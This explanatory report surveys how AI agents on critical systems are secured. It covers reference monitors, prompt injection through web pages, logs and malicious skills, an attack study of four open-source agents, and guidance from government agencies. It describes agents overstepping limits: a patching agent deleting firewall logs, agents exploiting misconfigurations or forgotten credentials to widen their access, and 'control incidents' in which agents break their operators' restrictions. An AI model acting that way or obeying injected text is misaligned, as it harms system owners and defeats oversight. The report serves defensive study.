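# Runtime security and verifiable execution for AI agents on critical systems

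## AI agents on critical systems and the security ideas behind the debate

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a cloud interface. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, runs the tools and returns the results to the model. The agent can use these tools to rewrite a company's code, restart its servers or, if connected to industrial equipment, send it commands.

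A system is critical when its failure or misuse causes wide or lasting harm. Power, water and factory systems clearly qualify. Code hosting also qualifies because one bad change to a popular library spreads to every program that includes the library, and cloud platforms do because many other services run on them.

Since the early 1970s, computer security has dealt with powerful programs that nobody fully trusts. Established security engineering means the principles and tools that predate AI agents, such as isolation, strong authentication, logging and patching. Engineers disagree about how far these principles and tools apply to a program that picks its next step from whatever text it has just read.

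### From a request to a changed system

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing as AI models that work on a user's behalf "by repeatedly calling tools in a loop". Each turn of the loop has a model output, a tool call and a result. For example, an engineer at an online shop might tell an agent that the checkout service is failing and ask it to find and fix the cause.

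1. The harness places the engineer's sentence in the model's context, which is the text the model receives on each pass. Standing instructions and a description of every available tool go in with it.
2. The model outputs a structured line that names a log-search tool and gives the service and the time range as arguments. Nothing has happened to the shop yet. The harness recognises the line as a tool call and runs the search, using credentials that the company issued for the agent.
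3. The harness appends the log lines to the context. They show a service that keeps running out of memory and restarting. On the next pass the model outputs a call that fetches the configuration file, and the file shows that someone halved the memory limit that morning.
4. The model outputs an edit that restores the old limit. What comes next depends on the tools. With one set, the agent submits the edit as a proposal and waits for a colleague. With another, it sends the edit straight to the cloud provider, which restarts the live service under the new limit.
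5. A second log search comes back clean. The model writes a closing message that contains no tool call, and the loop ends.

Each time the agent read or changed something, the harness turned a line of text into an operation with a name, a target and a set of credentials. The *action boundary* is the set of all interfaces where this happens, through which an agent can read or change anything outside its model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, lists file access, command execution, network communication and updates to stored state among these interfaces.

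Reading should be inside the boundary because a log search can bring hostile text into the context, and a simple request to an outside server can leak a password in its URL. It also matters how much each tool lets an agent do. A shell allows any action its credentials permit, while a tool built only to resize the checkout service limits the agent to that action.

### What agents did in 2026

An agent can read a system, propose a change to it, or make the change unattended. The public evidence is good for proposing changes but poor for reading systems and making changes unattended.

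The best evidence comes from GitHub, the largest code hosting platform. Developers there submit changes as pull requests, which are proposed edits that someone must merge before they enter the project. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the company's yearly count of activity on the platform, reports that more than 40 percent of the pull requests opened in September 2026 began with an agent's first draft, up from 17 percent in March. Those pull requests numbered 110 million, about six times the March number, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) notes that the company treats the share as a minimum because it counts only agents it can detect.

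An outside count is much lower. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), an index last updated on November 2, sampled the 1,805 most recent public pull requests and found a visible sign of an agent in 21 percent. Both numbers can be right, because GitHub's activity totals generally include private repositories, while an outsider sees only the traces that developers leave in public. The exact share is uncertain, but even the lower count found signs of an agent in about one in five public pull requests.

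Agents also review much of the code that agents write. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined repositories that receive both agent-written and human-written pull requests. About 71 percent of the agent-written pull requests received a recorded review. Agents alone reviewed 58 percent of those, humans alone reviewed 8 percent, and both reviewed the rest. These figures may miss some human review, since maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment.

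The last step, merging, has stayed with people, at least formally. Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, reconstructed the history of 29,585 pull requests involving five coding tools. Automated accounts merged only 54 of them, and a human had already reviewed 33 of those. Agents therefore decided at most 21 merges by themselves, or 0.07 percent of the sample, and possibly fewer, since a person may have set up the automation in advance. However, more than nine in ten pull requests in the sample date from the middle of 2025, well before the surge that GitHub recorded.

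A human merge is also weaker evidence of scrutiny than it sounds. In the same data, about three quarters of the pull requests that people started with OpenAI's tools were merged with no recorded review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, among projects that merge some changes unreviewed, 69 percent of agents' changes to tests were merged without review, compared with 25 percent of their bug fixes. For human authors, the rate was between 8 and 14 percent for every type of change. The difference between agents' test changes and bug fixes suggests that maintainers choose what to review by risk, and unreviewed merges of agents' work declined over the months studied. Still, a good part of agents' output gets no recorded human check beyond the merge itself.

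For cloud platforms, the best evidence of agent activity comes from *infrastructure as code*, text files describing servers, networks and permissions that a tool uses to create the real resources. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) collected about 349,000 pull requests that edit such files. Agents accounted for fewer than 100 a month before May 2025, and for 8,057 of roughly 35,400 in May 2026. Most of the agents' pull requests came from a developer's own account and could be identified only by traces in the commits. Maintainers merged 87 percent of these undisclosed pull requests and 79 percent of the human ones, but within a single repository they merged agents' pull requests slightly less often than humans'.

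These edits are more consequential than ordinary code changes. When agents added resources to an existing setup, about 24 percent of their pull requests also broadened permissions. Many teams configure their pipelines to apply a merged file automatically, so the merge is their last chance to stop the change from going live. The count by Barrak and colleagues stops at the merge and leaves out agents that skip the file and call the cloud provider directly, as in the second variant of the checkout repair, because those calls are recorded in the customer's private logs.

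The same three levels apply to operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or control physical processes such as power, water and manufacturing. An agent might read sensor histories, draft new controller code for an engineer to load, or, if it can get through the layers of the industrial network, write a new pressure setting to a live controller. Plant operators keep their change records in house, so OT has no figures comparable to GitHub's, and there is no usage data to support claims that agents already run physical plants or that they never will.

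### The vocabulary of protection

In 1972 James P. Anderson led a study for the US Air Force, which wanted users with different clearances to share one computer even if some of the programs on it were hostile. The study's central idea, which Anderson credited to a paper by G. Scott Graham and Peter Denning, was the *reference monitor*, a component that checks each requested action against a security policy and permits or refuses it. A *security policy* explicitly states which actions and information flows are permitted. In the checkout case, a gateway in front of the cloud provider that allows "resize checkout" and refuses "delete database" is a reference monitor. Anderson required that a reference monitor be tamper-proof, run on every request, and be small enough to analyse and test thoroughly.

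The *trusted computing base* consists of the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security to hold. For the gateway, these are its own code, the operating system under it and the file that holds its rules. If the company relies on a colleague to approve each change, the colleague is part of the trusted computing base too, so the review figures above are also relevant to the system's security.

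Much of the later argument starts from whether the model belongs in the trusted computing base. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that current agents in effect build their trusted computing base on the model, and that a model's behaviour is probabilistic. A monitor that refuses 99 percent of forbidden requests still lets through 1 percent, which an attacker can look for. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that designers should treat the model as untrusted, much as an operating system treats any program it runs, and enforce the rules from outside the model.

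Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gathered the field's design principles in a 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Two of these principles come up often in the debate about agents. *Complete mediation* requires every request to pass through the reference monitor. The gateway doesn't provide this if the agent also has a shell from which it can reach the cloud provider directly. *Least privilege* means giving a component only the permissions its task needs. For example, the checkout agent gets a credential that can read the service's logs and change its memory limit but cannot access the payment records.

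Least privilege limits access to information but does little to control what happens to it afterwards. *Information flow control* labels data by source or sensitivity and restricts where labelled data may go. The checkout agent may have good reason to read a file that contains a database password and to post to the shop's public status page, but text from the file must never reach the page. In conventional software, a system can follow the label from variable to variable. Tracking is much harder with a model, because any sentence it produces might derive from any text in its context.

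In 1988, Norm Hardy described the *confused deputy*, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. His example was a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler had permission to write to a directory that held both its usage statistics and the provider's billing file. A user with no access to the billing file named it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The system allowed this because it checked only the compiler's authority, not the user's.

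*Prompt injection* turns agents into confused deputies. It is text in material an agent reads that the agent wrongly treats as instructions. For example, suppose a stranger places an order and writes a command in the delivery notes. If the notes end up in the error log, the checkout agent may read the command there and carry it out with the company's credentials.

An agent closely resembles Hardy's compiler, but the compiler had a separate slot for the file name where a programmer could add a check, while a language model receives instructions and data as one stream. This difference matters because it leaves no separate input to check. Designers also cannot simply forbid agents to act on what they read, since an agent learns how to use a tool from the tool's documentation. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish harmful injection from useful adjustment by the source of the new text and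 how far it shifts the task. Both are matters of degree, but a reference monitor must either allow or deny each action.

### Four meanings of "verifiable"

*Verifiable execution* means that someone who does not trust the agent or its operator can check evidence of what ran and what it did. Vendors and researchers use "verifiable" for at least four separate properties, and a system can have any one of them without the others.

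**The expected software ran.** The usual evidence for this is *attestation*, a signed statement of which software a machine is running, backed in most cases by hardware. A security chip computes a fingerprint of the software as it loads and signs the fingerprint with a key that stays in the chip. The shop's bank could use attestation to confirm that the approved harness and gateway were in place during the checkout repair. The bank would not learn what the agent did with them, and it could not deduce this from knowing the software, because a model can give different outputs to the same prompt.

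**Each action obeyed a policy.** The evidence is the monitor's decision on every request, which an outsider can recheck by applying the same rules to the recorded requests. If the monitor is small enough, engineers may also be able to prove mathematically that it never permits a forbidden action. Both methods depend on complete mediation, because an action that bypasses the monitor produces no decision to check.

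Log designers commonly chain entries together so that later changes can be detected. If $e_n$ is the $n$th entry and $H$ is a function that reduces any text to a short fingerprint, the log stores $h_n = H(h_{n-1}, e_n)$ beside the entry. Editing an old entry changes its fingerprint and every later one, so an outsider who kept a copy of the latest fingerprint will notice. The chain protects entries the harness has written, but it cannot restore entries the harness never wrote or correct ones that were false from the start.

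**The outcome was what the user wanted.** This is the hardest property to establish, and most of the evidence for it comes from tests and human judgement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy captures the user's intentions, and calls this an open research problem.

If the checkout agent cleared the errors by turning off error logging, the error count would be zero, but customers still could not pay. The agent would be running in the approved harness, and the policy would permit the change because engineers change logging every week. The record would be intact and show exactly what happened. An operator could therefore truthfully advertise the run as verifiable in three of the four senses.

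The dispute involves two questions. The first is whether the behaviour of agents while they run has become a central engineering problem that calls for its own methods and specialists. The second is whether existing methods, from Anderson's monitor to the access controls that every cloud provider sells, are adequate if companies actually apply them. Answering the first does not settle the second, because an engineer may believe both that runtime behaviour is now the central problem and that the tools of the 1970s, competently used, already solve most of it.

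## The view that established security engineering is enough

Engineers who think established security engineering is enough treat an agent like any other untrusted program. An operating system's kernel, its core, checks whether a program may open a file. The check works the same way for a text editor as for malware, so the system does not need to predict what either will do. They think it matters little that a model is unpredictable, or that an attacker can mislead it, as long as something outside the model checks its requests.

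When an agent does damage, people who hold this view look for the missing control, such as a credential that granted too much access or a tool that performed no checks. Amazon, for example, blamed misconfigured access controls for an outage involving its coding agent Kiro. OpenAI has said that security fundamentals remain vital.

The security firm Quarkslab built a small medical assistant to demonstrate the argument. Its model had a tool that returned any medical record the model requested by patient number. A logged-in patient who asked for someone else's record got it. The firm then instructed the model to fetch only the logged-in patient's record. That stopped the direct request, but an instruction hidden in a web page still got the other record out. Finally, the firm changed the tool to take the patient number from the login session instead of the model, and the attack failed even with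 the original weak prompt.

The fix is an ordinary authorisation check, which works even if an attacker completely fools the model. But it relies on a simple rule, that patients may see only their own records. Quarkslab concedes that the problem becomes much harder when several agents interact.

Arguments for this view often conflate three claims: that the old principles still hold for agents, that mechanisms exist to enforce them, and that organisations use those mechanisms. The view depends on the first two. Its proponents blame the failures on organisations that didn't use the mechanisms, so evidence of careless deployment supports their explanation. But relying on established security engineering when putting agents on critical systems will work only if organisations start using the mechanisms.

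### The model as an untrusted user

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) pairs each part of an agent with a part of an operating system. The model corresponds to a user, who can ask for anything and may have been tricked. The harness corresponds to the kernel, because it stands between the user and everything worth protecting. Tools correspond to system calls, the fixed requests that a program can make to a kernel. *Skills*, which are add-on packages describing how to combine tools, correspond to installed programs. The model's context corresponds to working memory, the agent's files to the disk, the gateway for incoming messages to the network connection, and timed triggers to the scheduler.

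An operating system should stay secure when a user clicks on a phishing link, and by the same reasoning an agent should stay secure when a prompt injection succeeds. The researchers therefore assume that an attacker controls the model and examine what other defenses the agent has. Many of today's agents have very few. An operating system's kernel has privileges that user programs lack, and the hardware enforces the difference. In these agents, however, the model's decisions, tool execution, memory and file access all share one level of trust, and some of the security rules are only sentences in the prompt.

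Some established protections apply to AI agents almost unchanged. A sandbox can limit which files a tool accesses, and a network filter can limit which sites the tool contacts.

Other established controls need redesign. Phone apps declare the permissions they want, and agent skills could do the same, so that a weather skill can't read email. But someone would have to define permissions that fit such tasks, and users tire of approving them. Network filters must also control which accounts an agent may message, because an agent can leak data through a chat service that the firewall rightly allows.

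Process isolation needs even more work. An operating system gives each program its own memory, but the results of an agent's tool calls all go into the same context, where they can influence the next call. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each call a fresh context with only the data it needs. None of the agents they examined attempted this.

Operating systems can mark areas of memory as either writable or executable, which stops injected data from running as code. A model's context has no working equivalent, so Pirch and colleagues fall back on labelling untrusted text by its source and checking tool calls outside the model.

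### What four agents lacked

The researchers tested four open-source assistants that connect to a user's files, accounts and messages. OpenClaw is the popular original. IronClaw is a reimplementation built for security, and Nanobot is a minimal version whose core loop has fewer than 6,000 lines of code. NemoClaw is Nvidia's wrapper for running OpenClaw inside a container, a kind of sandbox.

Pirch and colleagues prepared 16 attacks, delivered through malicious skills or messages to the agent. They restored the machine to a clean state before every run, and a monitor attached to its kernel recorded whether the forbidden event happened. An attack counted as successful if it succeeded at least once in three attempts. The table shows how many of the attacks that applied to each agent were successful.

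| Protection tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the tool interface | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation of users and skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandboxing | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Network filtering | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Logging | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| All attacks | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

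The sandboxing results are the best evidence for the view that established security engineering is enough. OpenClaw runs without a sandbox by default, and an attacker could rewrite its code and read its stored credentials. The other three agents blocked both attacks. Nanobot blocked all five attacks in the group, but the researchers had to turn on its sandbox, which is off by default.

A sandbox around the whole agent protects the computer from the agent but does not separate two people who share that agent, so NemoClaw, which has one, still failed every test of separation between users and skills. All four agents disclosed one user's secret to another user and sent unsolicited messages to a third party.

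Pirch and colleagues argue that developers could improve security without new research by combining the protections that the four agents already have. Their results allow a rough check. Ten of the 16 attacks failed against at least one agent. Of the other six, two worked on every agent, and four did not apply to IronClaw but worked on every agent they did apply to. If the existing protections work together, combining them might therefore stop a little over 60 percent of these attacks. The researchers did not build the combination to test this.

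The choice of model also matters more than the analogy suggests. The main tests used an open-weight Qwen model. When the researchers repeated the OpenClaw attacks with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, without adapting the wording, only 5 of the 16 succeeded. The number of successful attacks on IronClaw fell only from 7 to 6. But a model's refusal is a weak barrier, because a simple prompt injection overcame one by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

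The study leaves out coding agents on the grounds that they are more tightly controlled. This limits what it can show about critical systems, since coding agents are the ones that most visibly change hosted code and cloud configurations.

### Credentials and identity

The mechanisms for credentials are further along. *Back to the Future*, published in August 2026 by two identity specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that many of the problems with agents' access are decades old and that usable standards exist. One, OAuth 2.0, lets a user grant a program limited access without handing over a password. Another, SPIFFE, gives programs their own identities. A third, DPoP, ties an access token to a secret key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. A company can already combine these standards to give the checkout agent a credential that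 works for one service and soon expires.

The standards are less mature where one agent hands work to another. Least privilege should apply to the receiving agent too, but the specifications for passing authority from one agent to the next are still in development. Consumer agents are an even harder case, because a shop's website may not be able to tell a customer from an agent using the customer's password.

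NIST itself has left basic questions open. A concept paper from February, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asked what counts as strong authentication for an agent, and whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task. NIST is also adapting its main catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to AI. On October 20, 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed single agents and groups of agents only as proposed use cases. (An executive order of September 2026 tells US agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".)

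### What governments advise

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is the fullest official statement of the established view. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NSA (2026) announced its release on April 30.

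The six agencies want organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline because, they say, "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems". Almost none of the steps they recommend before installing an agent are specific to AI. The agencies advise organisations to apply least privilege, replace permanent passwords and keys with credentials that expire when the job is done, vet outside components, and rehearse their response to an incident.

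For the agents themselves, the agencies recommend:

- giving every agent its own cryptographic identity, and refusing any agent that is missing from a central register
- checking identity and permission afresh on each request at a central decision point, which amounts to Anderson's reference monitor
- requiring human approval for costly actions such as system resets, with the designers or operators, never the agent, deciding which actions need it
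- keeping agents from writing to their own logs
- starting with little access and autonomy, and widening both only as tests support it

In one of their invented cases, a company gives a patching agent permission to write almost anywhere on its machines. An insider without administrator rights asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs. Narrower permissions or a check on who was asking would have prevented the deletion.

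Other recommendations have less precedent in ordinary IT security. The agencies suggest comparing an agent's stated intentions with its observed behaviour, watching for drift in its goals, and using a second agent to check new tasks against policy. They also concede that the tools and standards are immature, and that reliably validating an agent's security can be "nearly impossible" with current evaluation methods.

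The six agencies' most important restriction is that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. Keeping an unproven program away from important systems is itself good security practice, so a defender of the established view can cite this restriction as support. But the agencies support existing methods as a reason to hold agents back from critical work, and do not claim that those methods make such work safe. An operator who wants an agent to restart live services at a power company cannot cite this guidance as approval. For industrial systems, the agencies refer readers to separate guidance that CISA and its partners published in 2025.

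Newer US advice gives more detail on what agents change. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) sets out ten practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Nine of the ten measures under the practice on technical controls cite an existing NIST framework or incident guide. The exception is the advice to tell the agent clearly what its task covers.

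A measure can cite an old framework and still contain new content. One of the nine measures concerns channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Under another, defenders assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. The three agencies also define a new kind of event, the *control incident*, in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's restrictions without being directed to by the operator or an attacker. This definition centres on the AI system that caused the trouble, whereas NIST's existing definition of a cybersecurity incident centres on harm to a system or its information.

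The Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes lists of common risks. ASD's ACSC and its partners refer organisations to OWASP's general Top 10 before they install an agent, and to its generative AI project when they work out how someone might attack the agent. They warn that OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications concentrates on the models and may miss attacks unique to agents. Their reading list includes a separate OWASP Top 10 for agentic applications. Similarly, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks focused on agents on November 9, with comments open until December 18. Such lists help a team decide which attacks to defend against, but the team still needs a mechanism to defend against them.

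### Controls that organisations leave unused

The claim about practice is the weakest of the three. NIST describes people who share their own passwords with agents and companies that give agents permanent keys, which are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. Some run agents under an employee's local account, which lets the agent act as that employee with all of the employee's access. NIST says these are quick and convenient ways to get an agent working. Its account draws on public comments and discussions with industry, so it is good evidence that these habits are common, but it gives no counts to show how common.

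Human approval often fails as a substitute for narrow permissions. People who receive many requests learn to click "allow" without reading them, and NIST compares this to a known attack in which intruders send login prompts until the victim accepts one. Default settings matter for the same reason. Pirch and colleagues tested mostly default configurations because typical users run them, and they argue that security should not depend on a user's expertise. If they are right, vendors can close part of the gap by shipping agents with the sandbox on by default.

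Agents also make old security lapses more dangerous. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may exploit vulnerabilities or pick up forgotten credentials to widen its access. Most untrusted programs do not search for a way around an obstacle. Malware does, but defenders try to keep it off their machines, whereas a company installs an agent deliberately and gives it credentials. An agent that is only trying to finish its task may now find an administrator key that lay forgotten for years because only a determined intruder would have found it.

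## The view that agents need their own runtime assurance

Engineers who think agents need their own runtime assurance mostly accept least privilege, isolation and complete mediation as principles, but doubt the existing mechanisms for enforcing them. Someone who writes a phone app's permission list, a firewall rule or a sandbox profile knows roughly what the program will do before it runs. Nobody knows that about an agent, because the model chooses each step based on the result of the previous one. On this view, operators must constrain an agent's behaviour as it happens. They must also collect evidence of that behaviour during the run, since repeating the task later may produce a different sequence of steps.

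In control engineering, *runtime assurance* means that a simple, trusted monitor takes over from a complex controller before the system reaches a safety limit. Some writers on agents use the term more broadly. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) proposes a "Runtime Assurance Contract" in which every proposed action gets one of three verdicts: allow, require review or deny. The contract also has a schema for evidence, and the evidence gathered so far helps decide which component may take on the next task. If something looks wrong, the system can retry, switch to another component, hold a safe state or ask a person. The paper offers this as the minimum content of a policy and does not include an engine to enforce it.

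Christodorescu and colleagues make the most careful case that agents break old assumptions, and several of them developed it further in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*.

### A model inside the trusted computing base

Operating systems depend on the no-execute bit, a hardware setting that stops injected data from running as code, to work every time. Christodorescu and colleagues ask whether anyone could build memory protection on a no-execute bit that worked only with some probability. They think a company faces much the same problem if it relies on having trained a model never to do something.

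A persistent attacker will soon get past even a monitor that wrongly allows only 1 percent of forbidden requests. If each rewording of a request is an independent try, an attacker who makes $n$ tries gets through at least once with probability $1 - 0.99^n$, which is 63 percent after 100 tries and 95 percent after 300. Attackers can do better than random rewording by using optimisation software to search for inputs that look harmless. Adding a second model as a guard helps less than adding an independent check would. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites work in which attacks tuned to each component got past both the model and its guard.

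Cryptography can also fail by chance, since an attacker might guess a key, but cryptographers can bound that chance by assuming that some mathematical problem, such as factoring large numbers, is hard. Christodorescu and colleagues say it is unclear what the corresponding assumption would be for an agent. They call building provable defences on a probabilistic base challenging and perhaps impossible.

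The established view's answer is to keep the model out of the trusted computing base, and both papers agree. But designers often bring a model back in to write the policy. Quarkslab's programmers could write their rule once, because patients may see only their own records whatever they ask for. A task like "Fix the checkout service" doesn't specify which files and commands the agent may use, so someone has to work that out for the task. If a second model does this, or judges each action as it comes, the shop's security again depends on a model's output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls such models probabilistic reference monitors.

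This argument is strong for rules that depend on the task but weak for fixed rules. For example, the shop can use an ordinary credential to keep the checkout agent away from payment records, without involving a model in the decision.

### Clicks and commands without their meaning

A conventional computer checks requests at several layers, each of which handles its own kind of operation. The operating system can stop a browser from writing to certain folders. The browser controls which cookies are sent to which website, which the operating system could not do because it does not distinguish cookies from other data. An agent goes straight from an English request to a tool call, with no layers in between. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the result as a *semantic gap*, in which the policy concerns things that are not visible at the enforcement point.

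The gap is clear when an agent uses a web browser by clicking and typing. A click at a given spot on the screen might open a help page or cancel an order, so a rule about clicks would be useless. But to cancel the order, the browser has to send the website a message with a definite meaning. A proposed sandbox called ceLLMate therefore checks these messages instead of the clicks. It needs website developers to describe what their messages do, but it shows that checking actions at the right point can close some of the gap.

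Shell commands are harder to check. *ActPlane* (2026) explains that a check on tool calls can't follow a command once it starts running, because the command can launch other programs. The operating system can still monitor those programs, but only for which files and connections they use. In the checkout repair, it would detect the same write to a configuration file whether the process restored the memory limit or halved it again. *ActPlane* also reports that 95 percent of the policies that cover more than one event depend on context, while 42 percent of policies about content can be checked without it.

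*AgentKernel* (2026) tries to join the two levels. It first evaluates a tool call using the agent's identity, the source of its inputs and the tool's declared behaviour, then produces a list of permitted operations. The operating system restricts the tool to these operations from the moment it starts. A malicious tool should not be able to do anything outside the list, but if the first step gets the list wrong, the operating system will still enforce it.

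*AgenticOS* (2026) goes furthest, arguing that the system should check whether an effect fits the task the agent declared, instead of whether a process may access a resource. This is closer to what the user cares about, but nobody has built a small, dependable component that can judge it exactly, as one can for access. Giving up access checks would therefore be a bad trade. Designers can keep them as an outer limit and use judgements about intent to further restrict what the agent does within it.

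### Found instructions and the browser comparison

Suppose someone asks an agent to summarise an issue on GitLab, a code hosting site. The agent finds that the issue depends on another one and summarises both. Text that the agent found has changed its task, probably in a way the user likes. Prompt injection also changes an agent's task through text it finds, so designers cannot simply block all such changes without losing the helpful ones.

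Christodorescu and colleagues compare this with *dynamic code loading*, in which a program fetches and runs new code while it is already running. Web pages do this constantly, for example to show advertisements or maps. Browsers make it tolerable with several controls:

- Content Security Policy lets a site's owner say which outside scripts may load.
- The same-origin policy limits the page data that a script from elsewhere can read.
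- Sandboxed frames keep embedded content apart from the rest of the page.
- Subresource Integrity checks that a script has not changed since the developer approved it.

These controls depend on knowing where code came from and being able to confine it afterwards, and agents are poor at both. A script usually comes from a specific web address, while a sentence in a shared document might come from anyone who can edit it. A browser can put a script in its own frame, but a new instruction to an agent goes into the same context as everything else. Developers train models to give some sources priority over others, an approach called an instruction hierarchy, but again this only makes compliance probable. Websites also have owners who choose which code to include, whereas an agent's user gives it an incomplete task and expects it to find the missing instructions itself.

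Missing information about sources looks like the easier problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a web agent could label text by the site it came from, and that software makers could sign their documentation. A signature would prove who wrote the text, but not that the text is safe to follow. Confinement is much harder. Even a model that never obeyed instructions it found would still use the data it found, so a misleading example in a tool's documentation could lead it to call the tool with the wrong arguments.

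An operator of a critical system could also take a cruder approach and restrict an agent to text from sources the operator controls, much as Android discourages apps from loading new code at all. This would make the agent less useful, but that may be acceptable at a power company.

### Old principles, missing mechanisms

Christodorescu and colleagues conclude that the principles and techniques of established security engineering still apply and can stop many attacks on agents, but that some kinds of attack pose new problems and need new solutions. The later paper analyses eleven real attacks as violations of established principles. These researchers agree on principles with those who think established security engineering is enough, but disagree with them about whether all the necessary mechanisms exist.

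*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* names three that don't, including a dependable separation of instructions from data in the model's context. The researchers conjecture that persistent attackers will always get past separation that relies on the model, so they want the other two as further protection.

Another missing mechanism would translate a request in ordinary language into a formal policy, with some assurance that the two agree. Existing systems can enforce a formal policy strictly, but those that derive one from a request typically have a model do the translation and do not check that the policy matches the request.

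The last is information flow control that still works when data passes through a model. When a model reads several sources, the only safe assumption at present is that its output carries the labels of all of them. If the checkout agent reads a file containing a password and then a stranger's delivery note, everything it writes afterwards counts as both secret and untrusted, even a harmless "the service is back". Researchers call this *label explosion*. The labels are still correct in a cautious sense, but they no longer help anyone decide what to block.

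The paper predicts that these three mechanisms would eliminate a large share of attacks, but nobody can test this until the mechanisms exist. The prediction still narrows the disagreement, because companies can already buy good credentials and sandboxes but not these mechanisms.

### Whether static permissions fail

Others claim that the older methods themselves fail. The simplest version of this claim comes from the security industry, where many companies that promote "runtime security" as a new category also sell products for it. Palo Alto Networks' *Why Traditional Security Fails in the Age of Non-Deterministic AI* (February 2026) argues that rule-based tools cannot match AI's unpredictability, but describes no test in which an existing control failed. It recommends the company's own product, Prisma AIRS. In an interview with theCUBE (2026), Anand Oswal, who wrote the piece, presented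 a new version of the product with a gateway that applies runtime policies to agents.

The argument for the claim is weak because an access check works without predicting what a program will do, though a commercial interest in the claim does not make it false.

A better argument is that no single request may be wrong. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an email outside the company. Each step may be routine, while the two together may leak data. They describe a static permission as a rule that looks only at the agent and the action:

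$$f(\text{agent},\ \text{action})$$

They want a rule that also takes account of what has happened so far:

$$f(\text{agent},\ \text{steps so far},\ \text{next action},\ \text{state of the organisation})$$

The result is the probability that the next action violates a policy. Static permissions are the special case that ignores the history. The paper is conceptual and has no experiments, and two of its three authors list the company Kyvvu as an affiliation, but the logical point doesn't depend on either fact.

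Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawLess*, an April paper, make the same point about an agent that may both read a secret file and open an outside connection. With static permissions, they argue, one must assume the secret has leaked, so the operator has to forbid one or the other from the start. Their alternative takes away the connection only after the agent has read the file:

$$\text{Read}(\text{secret}) \Rightarrow \Box\, \neg\, \text{Write}(\text{outside connection})$$

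The box means "from then on". Lu and colleagues say that agents "fundamentally break the threat models" behind traditional security.

The rule is sensible, but the idea is decades old. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalised a practice from finance. An analyst may start with any company's confidential file. After reading an oil company's file, the analyst may still open a bank's but not a rival oil company's, so the system has to record who has read what. The paper also deals with people who breach the barrier together. One analyst might copy the oil company's data into the bank's file, where a colleague who works on the rival oil company could read it. Kaptein and colleagues use nearly the same case, with two agents, to argue that agents need a different approach.

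For programs that load outside code, Abadi and Fournet's *Access Control based on Execution History* (2003) proposed basing a program's rights on the code it has already run. As *History-based access control and secure information flow* describes the method, running a piece of code can reduce the program's permissions but never increase them. An operator could apply the same idea to an agent by withdrawing its right to change live services once it has read text from an unknown source.

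In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (August 2026), Tran, Dhesi and colleagues make the broader claim that traditional access control identifies a user or program once and then applies fixed permissions regardless of context. They cite the Palo Alto Networks article several times in support, once alongside NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, a 2020 standard that recommends nearly the opposite of what they criticise. NIST wants access decisions to take account of previously observed behaviour, and warns against treating every request after a login as equally valid. The standard covers applications as well as people. NIST acknowledges that organisations may not implement all of its principles fully, so Tran and colleagues may be right about what many companies run, but they are wrong if they mean that security engineers had no better approach available.

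Their argument about meaning is stronger. A firewall can block an unapproved service, but it cannot stop an agent from sharing information that an approved service should not have. For instance, a restaurant-booking service should not receive the medical details that a health app needs. Tran and colleagues would place a small program, a *sidecar*, beside each agent to intercept its messages and outside calls. Fixed rules would decide clear cases, and a component that weighs context would decide the rest. They concede that an attacker might mislead this component by manipulating the context the agent supplies. The component has the weakness that Christodorescu and colleagues find in any probabilistic monitor, but the fixed rules would still hold.

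Lu and colleagues assume that agents can mount sophisticated attacks on any security mechanism, but that the software and hardware enforcing the rules have no vulnerabilities. They admit that no software or hardware is free of vulnerabilities and try to keep the trusted part small. They report no test of how well that part withstands attack.

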